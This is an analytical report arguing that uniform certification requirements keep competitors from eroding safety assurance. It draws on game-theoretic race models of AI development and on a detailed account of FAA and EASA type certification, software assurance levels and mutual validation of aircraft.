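# Uniform certification requirements as protection against competitive erosion of assurance

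## Why competitors cut assurance and what a common requirement changes

Assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system is acceptably safe and having that evidence checked. For an airliner, it means structural tests, flight tests and engineering analyses, which an aviation authority reviews. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, it means mostly testing for dangerous capabilities and trying to break a model's safeguards. The assurance burden is the money and time this takes, plus any features a developer has to give up that would have sold. If each competitor gains by doing less assurance than its rivals, all of them end up doing less, which is the competitive erosion of assurance. A uniform certification requirement can stop this erosion. Nobody may sell the product until an authority has checked the evidence, so no competitor can get ahead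 by leaving it out.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives examples of what companies give up to develop AI carefully, besides the money they spend. Limiting the speed of self-driving cars reduces their performance, and a company that refuses to build certain facial-recognition systems forgoes revenue. Competition has the greatest effect on how much delay hurts a company. Three extra months of testing matter little to a monopolist but a great deal to a firm whose rival is ready to launch.

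### Voluntary practice and condition of sale

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against strep infections. Its control laboratory had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, retells this history and calls such a regime "approval regulation": a firm may not market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it, based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

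A certification requirement changes what happens when a company stops testing. A company that drops a voluntary test saves money and can keep selling its product, but if the test is required, the company can no longer sell the product legally. This is true even if the tests themselves are the same, and a conscientious company may voluntarily test more than any law would require.

Negligence law falls somewhere between the two. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They infer that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force, since a court may treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. That seems right, but a court rules only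 after the loss, and until then an owner who goes without a radio spends less than one who buys it.

In civil aviation the approval is a type certificate, an aviation authority's finding that an aircraft design meets its airworthiness standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. The authority and the manufacturer settle which requirements apply to the design and how the manufacturer will show compliance with each. The manufacturer runs the tests and analyses, and the authority checks the results against the requirements. The certificate covers the design, so every aircraft built to that design relies on the same finding.

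### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two firms make similar products, and each must choose between running a full assurance programme and skipping most of it. The profits below are invented figures in an arbitrary currency.

| | Firm B assures | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A assures** | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 13, B earns 53 |
| **Firm A skips** | A earns 53, B earns 13 | A earns 26, B earns 26 |

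If B assures, A earns 40 by assuring and 53 by skipping assurance. If B skips, A earns 13 by assuring and 26 by skipping. A therefore earns 13 more by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both skip and earn 26 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had assured. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless, because a manager at A who would much prefer a market in which everyone assures still earns 13 less by assuring.

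The case for a rule rests on people outside the firms, such as passengers and bystanders, who bear part of the harm when the product fails and whose losses don't appear in either firm's profits. The firms' own losses alone don't justify a rule, because a price war has the same structure, as Askell and colleagues point out, and customers welcome it.

If an authority inspects the firms and fines any that skipped assurance, skipping becomes less profitable than assuring, whatever the rival does, once the expected penalty (the chance of detection multiplied by the fine) exceeds 13. With a 20% chance of detection the fine must exceed 65, and with a 5% chance it must exceed 260. Both firms then assure, earn 40 each and pay no fine. A condition of sale achieves the same result without an inspector having to catch anyone, because the seller must present the evidence or forgo the sales.

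Each firm gains 14 from a rule that works, so it has some reason to ask for one. Microsoft, for example, called for regulation that would require companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition. But if certification fees, paperwork and waiting cost each firm more than 14 on top of the assurance itself, both firms would have been better off in the unregulated market, at least counting only their own gains and losses.

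The result changes when the rule binds only one firm. If A faces the penalty and B does not, A assures and B skips, leaving A with 13 and B with 53. A would have earned 26 with no rule, so the one-sided rule leaves it worse off. A now has good reason to lobby against the rule, move to wherever B is, or demand that the rule cover B as well. Askell and colleagues expect relocation to be a problem in AI, since private AI companies can generally move easily and governments may then compete for them by regulating less. A firm that binds itself by a promise is also in A's position, which is why some AI developers have reserved the right to relax their promises when a competitor does less.

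### What the race models add

The table has only two firms, each with only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the amount of safety and the number of competitors vary. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

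Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

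and where *μ* is at least *e* × *n* every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half and so an even chance of disaster. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero.

In this model, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both capabilities are public. In the second case, a team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. In the third, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The result concerns knowledge of capability, so it is not an argument against publishing safety evidence as such. For AI models, though, safety evidence is hard to separate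 from information about capability, because a test for a dangerous capability also measures capability.

These results assume that the winner takes everything, that each unit of safety given up adds exactly one unit of speed, that the race happens once, and that there are no customers, courts or regulators. These are strong assumptions, and they fit poorly for two manufacturers that sell aircraft side by side for decades. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing the direction of each effect than its size. In the case above, more competitors, more hostility and more reward for corner-cutting all lower safety. However, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

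Askell and colleagues' argument requires only a moderate first-mover advantage. They concede that there may be none, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and enter a market whose rules are already clear. They treat responsible development as a choice between cooperating and defecting, and name five conditions that favour cooperation: trust that the others will cooperate, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from defecting alone, and a large loss when everyone defects.

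In the two-firm table, trusting B to assure makes no difference to A's choice, because A gains 13 by skipping whether B assures or skips. Trust matters only after something else has reduced the profit from skipping alone. Suppose customers find out who skipped, and that profit falls from 53 to 35. If B assures, A now does better by assuring too (40 against 35), but if B skips, A still does better by skipping (26 against 13). A should therefore assure if it thinks the chance that B will assure is above 13/18, or about 72%.

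Repeated dealings also help, since a firm can respond to a rival's skipping assurance by skipping it next time, but only if the firm notices. Askell and colleagues list among the weaknesses of their analysis the assumption that each company understands what the other is doing. This assumption is especially doubtful for assurance, because a firm can see a rival's product and launch date but can rarely tell whether the rival skipped a test.

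Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what happens when one competitor holds back alone. Three AI laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each bears only part of the danger its speed adds but keeps all of the improvement in its odds of winning the market. When they race, they spend 50% and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule holds all three to the same low share, the risk falls to 6%. Lone restraint thus achieves about 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. A voluntary pledge would not hold in this model, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The 75% is an input borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With an input of 25%,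 the difference in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

Another of Gan's results applies more directly to certification. If every laboratory must raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but remains free to choose its speed, capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. The laboratories offset part of the safety gain by racing harder on speed, which the rule does not cover. A uniform requirement may therefore provide less safety than its text suggests, even if every laboratory complies fully.

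There is also some experimental evidence, though it comes from individuals playing a game, not from firms. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The preregistered hypothesis that a higher maximum would make people more careful was not supported, as the 60% and 90% groups behaved alike. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted unsafe choices, and participants who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often.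 If these results carry over to companies, a heavier penalty will deter less than its size suggests, and a single company seen cutting assurance will lead many of its competitors to do the same.

### When firms do not race

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces together penalize drug companies for their failures. Each of these can work without the others, but only under conditions that are not easy to meet.

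When customers can judge how safe a product is, they pay less for a risky version, and a firm with a bad record loses sales for years. But passengers cannot evaluate flight software, and buyers of a complex AI model can hardly judge its safety either. Even the developer may not know how its model will fail.

Where the seller pays for accidents, competition can instead raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one supplier's AI model and bear the cost when it misbehaves, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice. A firm that makes its version safer lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its work.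 Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, which probably explains most of the contrast with the race models.

Liability works like the fine in the two-firm example, with an accident in place of the inspector. It fails when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose skipping creates a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 in harm. The expected harm is 50, far above the 13 that skipping earns. But a firm with assets of 400 can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is 4 and it skips. American law openly accepts such a gap for nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry, although the possible damage has no cap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) nonetheless defends liability as a deterrent even against existential disasters,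 if it is large enough, and recommends combining it with sharing the winner's prize. This defence is hard to accept for the worst cases, in which no court would be left to collect damages. Askell and colleagues take the opposite view, that a company can be held liable only for accidents short of catastrophe.

Fear of a common disaster can also lead firms to restrain themselves without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each race or pause, and both lose everything if a disaster strikes. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps both firms permanently slow if they start level. According to Gan's account of the paper, high risk rules out perpetual racing. Firms may therefore hold back, but only if they themselves believe the danger is great.

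An industry may also regulate itself. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

### Three meanings of "uniform"

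A requirement can be uniform in the sense that the same rule applies to every competitor. This kind of uniformity is the easiest to verify because the text of a law or standard is public.

A requirement can also be uniform in how strictly the authorities check compliance. Suppose the two firms face the same rule and the same fine of 80, but A's authority catches 20% of violations and B's catches 10%. The expected penalty for skipping assurance is 16 for A, which assures, and 8 for B, which skips. A earns 13, and B earns 45 after its expected fine. Although the written rule is identical for both firms, A is hardly better protected than when the rule bound A alone.

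A requirement can also be uniform in what it costs per unit sold. A test programme of fixed size costs ten times as much per aircraft for a producer that sells 50 as for one that sells 500. Neither the same rule nor equally strict checking guarantees that a requirement is competitively neutral, meaning that it gives no competitor an advantage over another. An authority that goes easier on a small producer to even out the cost per aircraft is no longer checking everyone equally, so these aims can conflict. This report therefore compares the aviation, shipping and AI cases on the rule, the checking and the cost.

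## Boeing and Airbus under the same certification rules

Boeing in the United States and Airbus in Europe build most of the world's large airliners and sell them to the same airlines. Boeing first seeks a type certificate from the FAA and Airbus from EASA, and each then needs the other authority's approval to sell in that authority's market. The airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes, Part 25 in the United States and CS-25 in Europe, are much the same. A manufacturer that wants to spend less on assurance than its rival must therefore save within the certification process, by testing less than the rules intend or by getting an authority to accept weaker evidence.

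### From application to certificate

The date of the application decides which version of the standards a new design must meet. A manufacturer could apply years before its design is mature and so lock in older, easier rules. The FAA and EASA limit this by making an application for a large airliner valid for five years. EASA's *Aircraft certification* allows for an extension. However, under the agency's work instruction for its staff, *Certification Process for TC, RTC, STC, Changes, Repairs, ETSO Authorizations* (2025), EASA can reconsider which rules apply when it extends the period.

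The applicant also submits a certification plan. The FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), an order mainly for its own staff, lists what the plan must contain, including a description of the design, the standards the applicant thinks apply, how it will show compliance with each, the articles it will test and a schedule. FAA staff should reject the application if the plan suggests that the applicant does not understand how much work is involved. At this stage, EASA checks whether the company is eligible and capable, which for an airliner means having an approved design organisation.

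The authority then settles the certification basis, the list of standards that the design must meet. A manufacturer can try to do less by arguing, sometimes correctly, that a standard does not fit its aircraft. If a design has a novel feature that the standards did not foresee, the FAA writes a special condition, which should neither raise nor lower the existing level of safety. If a design does not literally comply with a rule but has features that compensate, the FAA can make a finding of equivalent safety. It can also grant an exemption if doing so benefits the public and either does not harm safety or keeps it at least equal to what the rule provides. Similarly, under *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, EASA may accept mitigating factors in place of a specification only if the design still meets the safety objective.

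The engineers who deal with the manufacturer day to day cannot grant these concessions alone, because a central FAA office decides on special conditions and equivalent-safety findings and handles petitions for exemption. The FAA normally publishes special conditions and exemption petitions for comment. It does not seek comments on equivalent-safety findings, but it lists them on the aircraft's data sheet and releases a memorandum explaining each. A rival can therefore see most of what a competitor has obtained and ask for the same. The FAA can also apply a special condition to later designs with the same feature. In the 1980s, for example, it used special conditions for small aeroplanes with composite primary structures, and in 1993 it added standards for composites to the general rules.

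If a manufacturer offers to meet a special condition voluntarily, FAA staff should still propose it formally. The manufacturer then cannot later drop the extra work to save money. In return, once the two have agreed on the certification basis, the FAA does not impose new policy on the project unless it has already ordered changes elsewhere to correct the same unsafe feature.

The manufacturer next proposes a means of compliance, which may be a ground test, a flight test, a calculation, an inspection or a demonstration that the design resembles one already approved. A calculation usually costs much less than a test to destruction, so the manufacturer has reason to propose calculations wherever it can. But the authority must agree to the method, and the manufacturer seeks that agreement before most of the evidence exists, when neither side knows which method would give the more favourable result.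 EASA also uses this review to set its level of involvement, which is how closely it will examine each part of the project. The manufacturer proposes a risk assessment, and EASA's experts review it before setting that level.

A manufacturer could try to pass a test with a specially made part that is stronger than the ones it will sell, so FAA inspectors check that the test article conforms to the design. The certification plan must identify any feature that needs special attention, such as a dimension at one end of its permitted range. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first. The FAA reviews their results, authorises the official flight tests and then has its own pilots or their designees fly or evaluate them. On simpler projects the staff may combine or skip some steps, but never the authorisation for an official flight test.

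The authority then makes its findings of compliance, and this is probably the stage where a manufacturer has the most room to do less. No authority reads everything. EASA describes its work in this phase as sampled verification, and the FAA delegates findings to some of the manufacturer's own staff. A company could therefore do thin work where it expects no one to look. This would be legally risky. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) states that the applicant must certify that the design meets the agreed standards, and knowingly making a false statement to the FAA is a crime. But poor work done in good faith is harder to catch.

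Commercial pressure is strongest at the end of certification. EASA's final phase on a large project usually starts around six months before the planned certificate date, and problems often turn up late, when an airliner may already have customers and delivery dates. EASA sorts the open items by seriousness. A failure to comply with the certification basis blocks the certificate until the manufacturer fixes it, obtains a deviation or an equivalent-safety finding, or accepts a limitation on how airlines may use the aircraft. Less serious items can wait until after the certificate is issued, with an agreed deadline. FAA staff are not allowed to promise a certificate by a fixed date when they sign a project plan, so the manufacturer bears the cost of a delay.

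The manufacturer also needs approval for its factory, and its duties continue after the first delivery. It must report dangerous failures to the authority, which can issue an airworthiness directive that every operator of that aircraft type must follow. Poor work before certification can therefore lead to repairs across a whole fleet. This gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful even when inspectors might miss a problem, although a manager under pressure to deliver this year may give little weight to repairs ten years away.

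### How much assurance software needs

The assurance an aircraft's software needs depends on what could happen if the software went wrong. A joint committee of the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, wrote the standard for this assurance. RTCA published it in 2011 as DO-178C, and EUROCAE publishes the same content as ED-12C. Both the FAA and EASA accept the standard as a means of compliance. It is not a law, so an applicant may propose another method, but must then persuade the authority that the method is as good. A company that makes flight computers for both Boeing and Airbus can therefore follow one standard for both.

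Before programming starts, engineers assess what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions were lost or behaved wrongly. The worst effect the software could contribute to normally determines its design assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developer must satisfy. An objective might be that the code matches its requirements, or that tests cover every requirement. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

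| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition shown to matter |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 | Each decision both ways |
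| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 62 | 5 | Each statement at least once |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Levels B and A have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires more testing. For example, a command might let a thrust reverser open if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled either of two levers. At level C, a single test in which the reverser opens could be enough to run every statement. Level B needs at least two tests, one in which the reverser opens and one in which it stays shut. At level A, the developer must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests. With ten conditions, the minimum is eleven tests, compared with 1,024 possible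 combinations.

The standard relies on this kind of rigour because nobody can measure the reliability that regulators want. Their limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is about one in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the record of similar valves, but software does not wear out, and an error in it stays hidden until someone finds it or particular circumstances trigger it.

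The obvious way for a developer to save money is to argue for a lower software level. Reclassifying a failure from major to minor removes 36 of the 62 objectives. The authority can review the safety assessment behind the classification, but that assessment includes judgements about how pilots will react to a failure, and these can be wrong. EASA also sometimes leaves later audits to the manufacturer's own design organisation, after auditing the manufacturer's software methods and the competence of its engineers. DO-178C gives limited protection against mistaken requirements, since a program can satisfy all 71 objectives while correctly implementing a requirement that is wrong.

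### Hunt's study of AI in aviation

AI fits this system badly because DO-178C expects engineers to trace each part of the code to a requirement, but a neural network gets most of its behaviour from training data. If competition were strong enough to erode assurance in aviation, one might expect firms to put AI into aircraft before anyone had agreed how to show it was safe.

Will Hunt looked for signs of competitive erosion in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 study for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. He interviewed practitioners and examined how aviation firms were using automation. Gupta's (2020) summary of the study, which has the same title, reports as its main result that there was little evidence that competitive pressure will overwhelm safety, and even a gentle race to the top. Firms were using AI for predictive maintenance,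 route planning and decision support, but not to control the flight. Military aviation was even more cautious.

Hunt gives several reasons. Failures are extremely expensive, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had recently shown, and they expose a manufacturer to fines, lost contracts and a damaged reputation. An accident also frightens passengers away from the whole industry, so firms discourage each other from competing on safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Aviation firms are also unusually open about their mistakes. Certification is slow, and many firms prefer not to deploy AI commercially until regulators have settled the standards.

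These reasons mix the effects of regulation, reputation and industry custom, which interviews cannot easily separate. Hunt treats airlines' thin margins as a reason to automate, so the absence of a race is informative. But it may partly reflect the state of the technology in 2020, when firms had little ready to sell that put a neural network in charge of flight controls. People who work in aviation also have an interest in describing it as careful. The study is better evidence that firms did not try to get around certification with AI than that they would have held back without certification.

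### What certification costs

Good figures for the cost of certifying an airliner are scarce. Mislav Tolusic, of the venture capital firm Marlinspike, writes in *Aerospace America* that manufacturers spend hundreds of millions of dollars just to certify one, but he gives no source. Dourado writes in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* that developing an airliner through type certification can cost billions, but this covers all of development, not just the proof that the design is safe. Both writers want lighter regulation, though that does not make their numbers wrong.

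The added cost of certification is also hard to define. A careful manufacturer would fatigue-test a new wing even if no authority required it, so most of the test's cost is not added by certification. But a manufacturer may install an extra backup system only because the standards require it, and that cost appears in the design budget. The added cost could therefore be well below or well above what a company spends on its certification department.

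The figures for schedule are slightly better. Tolusic cites the FAA as saying that a new aircraft takes five to nine years to certify and a change to an existing design three to five. The Boeing 787 took eight years, while the DC-3 entered service in 1936, two years after Douglas began developing it. These periods include time spent designing the aircraft, building prototypes and finding faults that the manufacturer would have to correct anyway, so they do not show how much sooner the 787 would have carried passengers without a certification requirement.

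One part of the cost differs by authority. EASA charges applicants such as Airbus for its certification work, with fees that rise with the size of the aircraft. The FAA does not charge American manufacturers such as Boeing for a type certificate, and taxes, including those on airline tickets, pay for most of its work. Boeing does pay EASA when it seeks European approval, and it pays the salaries of the employees who make findings for the FAA under delegation, which narrows the difference. Even a fee of 5 million dollars a year for eight years would total 40 million, or 0.3% of what Tolusic gives as the development cost of the 787. A fee of that size is unlikely to decide a contest between Boeing and Airbus, though it could matter to a smaller company.

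### Has certification slowed innovation?

Uniform rules could protect assurance and still be too burdensome for every manufacturer. Tolusic argues that the FAA's requirements have raised the cost of new aircraft so much that manufacturers keep modifying old designs, investors stay away, and no newcomer can challenge Boeing and Airbus. His main evidence is a series of development costs in constant 2004 dollars.

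| Aircraft | Development cost | Increase over the 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-6 | $144 million | |
| Boeing 707 | $1.3 billion | |
| Airbus A380 | $14.4 billion | 11 times |
| Boeing 787 | $13.4 billion | 10 times |

The timing does not fit his explanation well. The FAA was founded in the year the 707 entered service, 12 years after the DC-6 did. Costs rose about ninefold between those two aircraft, or some 20% a year. From the 707 to the A380 and the 787 they rose by a factor of 10 or 11, but over about half a century, which is only 4 to 5% a year. The arrival of the FAA therefore did not start the rise, although the comparison is not a clean test of certification, because the American government had certified aircraft types since the 1920s.

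The amounts are a bigger problem for the argument. If certifying the 787 cost between 300 and 900 million dollars, which is one reading of Tolusic's "hundreds of millions", it made up 2 to 7% of the development cost. Without the full 900 million, the 787 would still have cost 12.5 billion, over nine times as much as the 707. The A380 met broadly the same standards as the 787 and can take off at about two and a half times the weight, yet it cost only 7% more to develop. The 787 was the first airliner made mostly of composites, and that choice and the way Boeing organised the work probably affected its cost more than the certification rules did.

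Growing complexity thus better explains most of the rise. The DC-6 had piston engines, the 707 was a jet, and the 787 depends on large amounts of software. But certification also contributes to complexity. Aircraft have duplicate systems partly because regulators want them, and each added system brings more interactions to analyse and test. Four aircraft are too few to show how large this indirect effect is.

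Some of the other evidence concerns matters other than certification. Tolusic points out that the 707 cruised at 525 knots and the 787 cruises at 488, but airlines have good reason to prefer a slower aircraft that burns less fuel. The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which the FAA finalised in 1973, did discourage a whole class of aircraft. But it is an operating rule, adopted because of sonic booms, and would have had the same effect if certification had cost nothing.

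Tolusic also considers the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours unrealistic, since all the 737s ever built had flown only 264 million hours by 2014. But the limit applies to each possible failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those accidents caused by system failures. They wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours, assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them. If 100 failures each occurred at the limit, 264 million hours would produce about 26 accidents, so the target is hardly impossibly strict. Tolusic also argues that flying need be no safer than driving, but this is a disagreement about how much risk passengers should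 accept.

A more persuasive form of the objection is that heavy certification can make flying less safe. Dourado quotes an FAA document in which the agency concedes that overly stringent requirements can keep companies from adopting technology that would improve safety. A company with a better warning system may leave it out of an older aircraft if getting the change approved costs more than the system will earn. Congress acted on a similar concern in 2013, when it directed the FAA to streamline its reviews of small aeroplanes. The change could have shown how lighter procedures affect cost, innovation and accidents, but the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had no performance measures for judging the revised rules.

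The FAA now wants to simplify the process for airliners too. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the agency intends to update its standards so that new designs need fewer exemptions, special conditions and equivalent-safety findings. A bill introduced in the Senate in February 2026 would require the FAA to publish expected time ranges for particular steps. According to Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, it would also require the FAA to specify when a manufacturer must submit an issue paper, the document in which the two sides work out a significant technical or regulatory question. Such changes could save time without weakening any standard, but they would help Boeing before Airbus because Boeing's new designs go to the FAA first.

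## How the FAA and EASA accept each other's aircraft

EASA decides whether to approve a Boeing that the FAA has certified through a process called validation, and the FAA does the same for an Airbus that EASA has certified. The two authorities' written rules let each re-examine part of the other's work and specify in some detail how much. If EASA repeated everything the FAA did, the manufacturer would have to do much of the assurance work twice, but if EASA accepted the FAA's certificate without any review, nothing would protect European passengers if the FAA had been lax.

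### The convention, the agreement and the procedures

Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets minimum airworthiness standards and makes the country where a design originates responsible for that design. If those standards are met, other countries must recognise an individual aircraft's airworthiness certificate, so an Airbus on the French register can fly to New York. But before an American airline can put the same model on the American register, the FAA must approve the design, and the convention does not oblige the FAA to rely on EASA's work.

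The United States and the EU filled this gap with a treaty, the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*. They signed it in 2008, and it took effect on 1 May 2011 (Breaking Travel News, *EU and US conclude cooperation agreement on civil aviation safety*). The aims in its preamble are a high level of safety and a lighter economic burden from redundant oversight. Each side must accept the other's findings on the terms set out in the annexes, but it need not accept the other's standards, so a Boeing sold in Europe must meet European rules even where FAA staff check compliance. Each side also keeps the right to set its own level of protection and to act immediately against a danger.

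*Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* applies the agreement to aircraft designs. Under the annex, the FAA takes initial applications only from companies in the United States, and EASA only from companies in the EU, so a manufacturer cannot choose whichever authority is easier.

The detailed procedures are in the *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, which the FAA and EASA write together. According to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page, the current version, Revision 7, took effect on 18 November 2023, and an amendment followed on 10 June 2025. The amendment mainly concerns the documents that accompany exported parts and does not change the validation of new airliners.

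### Three routes to approval

The procedures sort designs and design changes by how much the second authority needs to know about them.

| Route | Typical cases | What the second authority does | Limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, repair designs, simple major changes that leave the certificate as it is | Nothing, and it receives no application | No work at all |
| Streamlined validation | Simple changes that need a reissued certificate; new piston engines and propellers without special conditions or exemptions | Checks that the paperwork is complete and issues its own approval | 4 working hours for a change, 8 for a type certificate |
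| Technical validation | All new airliners; changes that involve new technology, exemptions or special conditions | Examines selected subjects | 25% of the work of a full certification |

The home authority chooses the route. If EASA thinks the FAA has wrongly classed a change as simple, EASA must still process the application under that classification and can only mark the case for a later audit. This is probably the weakest point in the arrangement, because a home authority that wanted to spare its manufacturer a second examination could class a difficult change as simple, and the other authority might find out only after airlines were flying the changed aircraft.

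The hour limits rule out any engineering review, because eight hours is enough time for an official to confirm that a file contains the right documents but not to assess an engine independently.

### A new airliner goes to Europe

Suppose an American manufacturer designs an airliner that is conventional except for a type of battery that no authority has approved. As a new airliner, it must go through technical validation. The FAA sends EASA an application that describes the aircraft, the European standards that should apply, and the proposed way of showing compliance with each. The application also lists every exemption, special condition and equivalent-safety finding at the FAA, and anything novel in the design. EASA therefore sees from the start any concession the manufacturer has won from the FAA.

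The manufacturer can apply to EASA at the same time as to the FAA or wait until the American certification is well advanced. Applying early lets it learn of European requirements while it can still change the design. If it waits, it may have to redesign a part or repeat a test. EASA generally judges the aircraft by the airworthiness standards in force on the date of the application to the FAA, so a late applicant does not face newer standards, but it has fewer inexpensive ways to meet the old ones.

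EASA's engineers first learn about the design in meetings with the FAA and the manufacturer. They then write a work plan listing the subjects they will examine, which must meet agreed criteria. The battery qualifies because it is new technology. Other qualifying subjects are existing technology used in a novel way, new exemptions or special conditions, and methods of showing compliance that the two authorities have not previously agreed on.

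The American standard, Part 25, is stricter than the European standard, CS-25, in some places and less strict in others. The authorities publish a list of significant differences, those that would require a design change, an extra demonstration of compliance, a change to an approved manual or a limit on how airlines may operate the aircraft. For most of these differences, FAA staff check the aircraft against the European rule on EASA's behalf. EASA becomes involved where either authority has little experience with the rule and applying it takes judgement.

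EASA also publishes a list of safety emphasis items, subjects it wants to consider on every aircraft of a given class. A subject can be on the list because the two authorities interpret the same rule differently, because of accident or risk data, or because EASA is already acting on a known danger. The authorities have agreed to revise the list often and to try to shorten it.

Even within the work plan, EASA's engineers need a reason and their managers' approval to read the test reports. The usual reasons are that the issue is new to EASA and calls for judgement, or that a similar design has had an accident or incident. The engineers would probably ask for the battery's fire tests but not for the fatigue analysis of a conventional wing, since the FAA makes that finding for both authorities. EASA's pilots normally fly the aircraft, but they are not allowed to use these flights to repeat the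 FAA's tests.

When EASA has finished its review, the FAA states in writing that the aircraft complies with the European certification basis, and EASA issues its own certificate. EASA separately checks material that it treats as part of the type certificate but the FAA handles differently, such as the minimum training for pilots and cabin crew.

### Disagreements

If the two authorities interpret a rule differently, the interpretation of the authority that issued it prevails. EASA therefore decides what CS-25 means, even when an FAA engineer is applying it. This prevents a manufacturer's home authority from weakening a foreign standard by interpreting it leniently.

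Other disputes go from the project managers to their superiors and, if necessary, to a Certification Oversight Board with managers from both authorities. The FAA must use this process to question any subject in EASA's work plan that falls outside the criteria. The FAA and the European Commission jointly chair a higher body, the Bilateral Oversight Board, which decides by consensus with one vote for each side.

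If consultations fail, either side can suspend its acceptance of the disputed findings. It must give written reasons, and the suspension begins 30 days later. Approvals from before that date remain valid. EASA can also apply pressure more simply by withholding its own certificate until it is satisfied. A manufacturer with European customers waiting can seldom sustain a long dispute.

### Checking the authorities themselves

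Each authority audits a sample of the other's approvals that it accepted without a technical review. For approvals that required no application, it draws the sample every year from a list the other authority supplies. The audits can lead to changes in the procedures or to new safety emphasis items, but an authority should not use them to reopen a past approval unless it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

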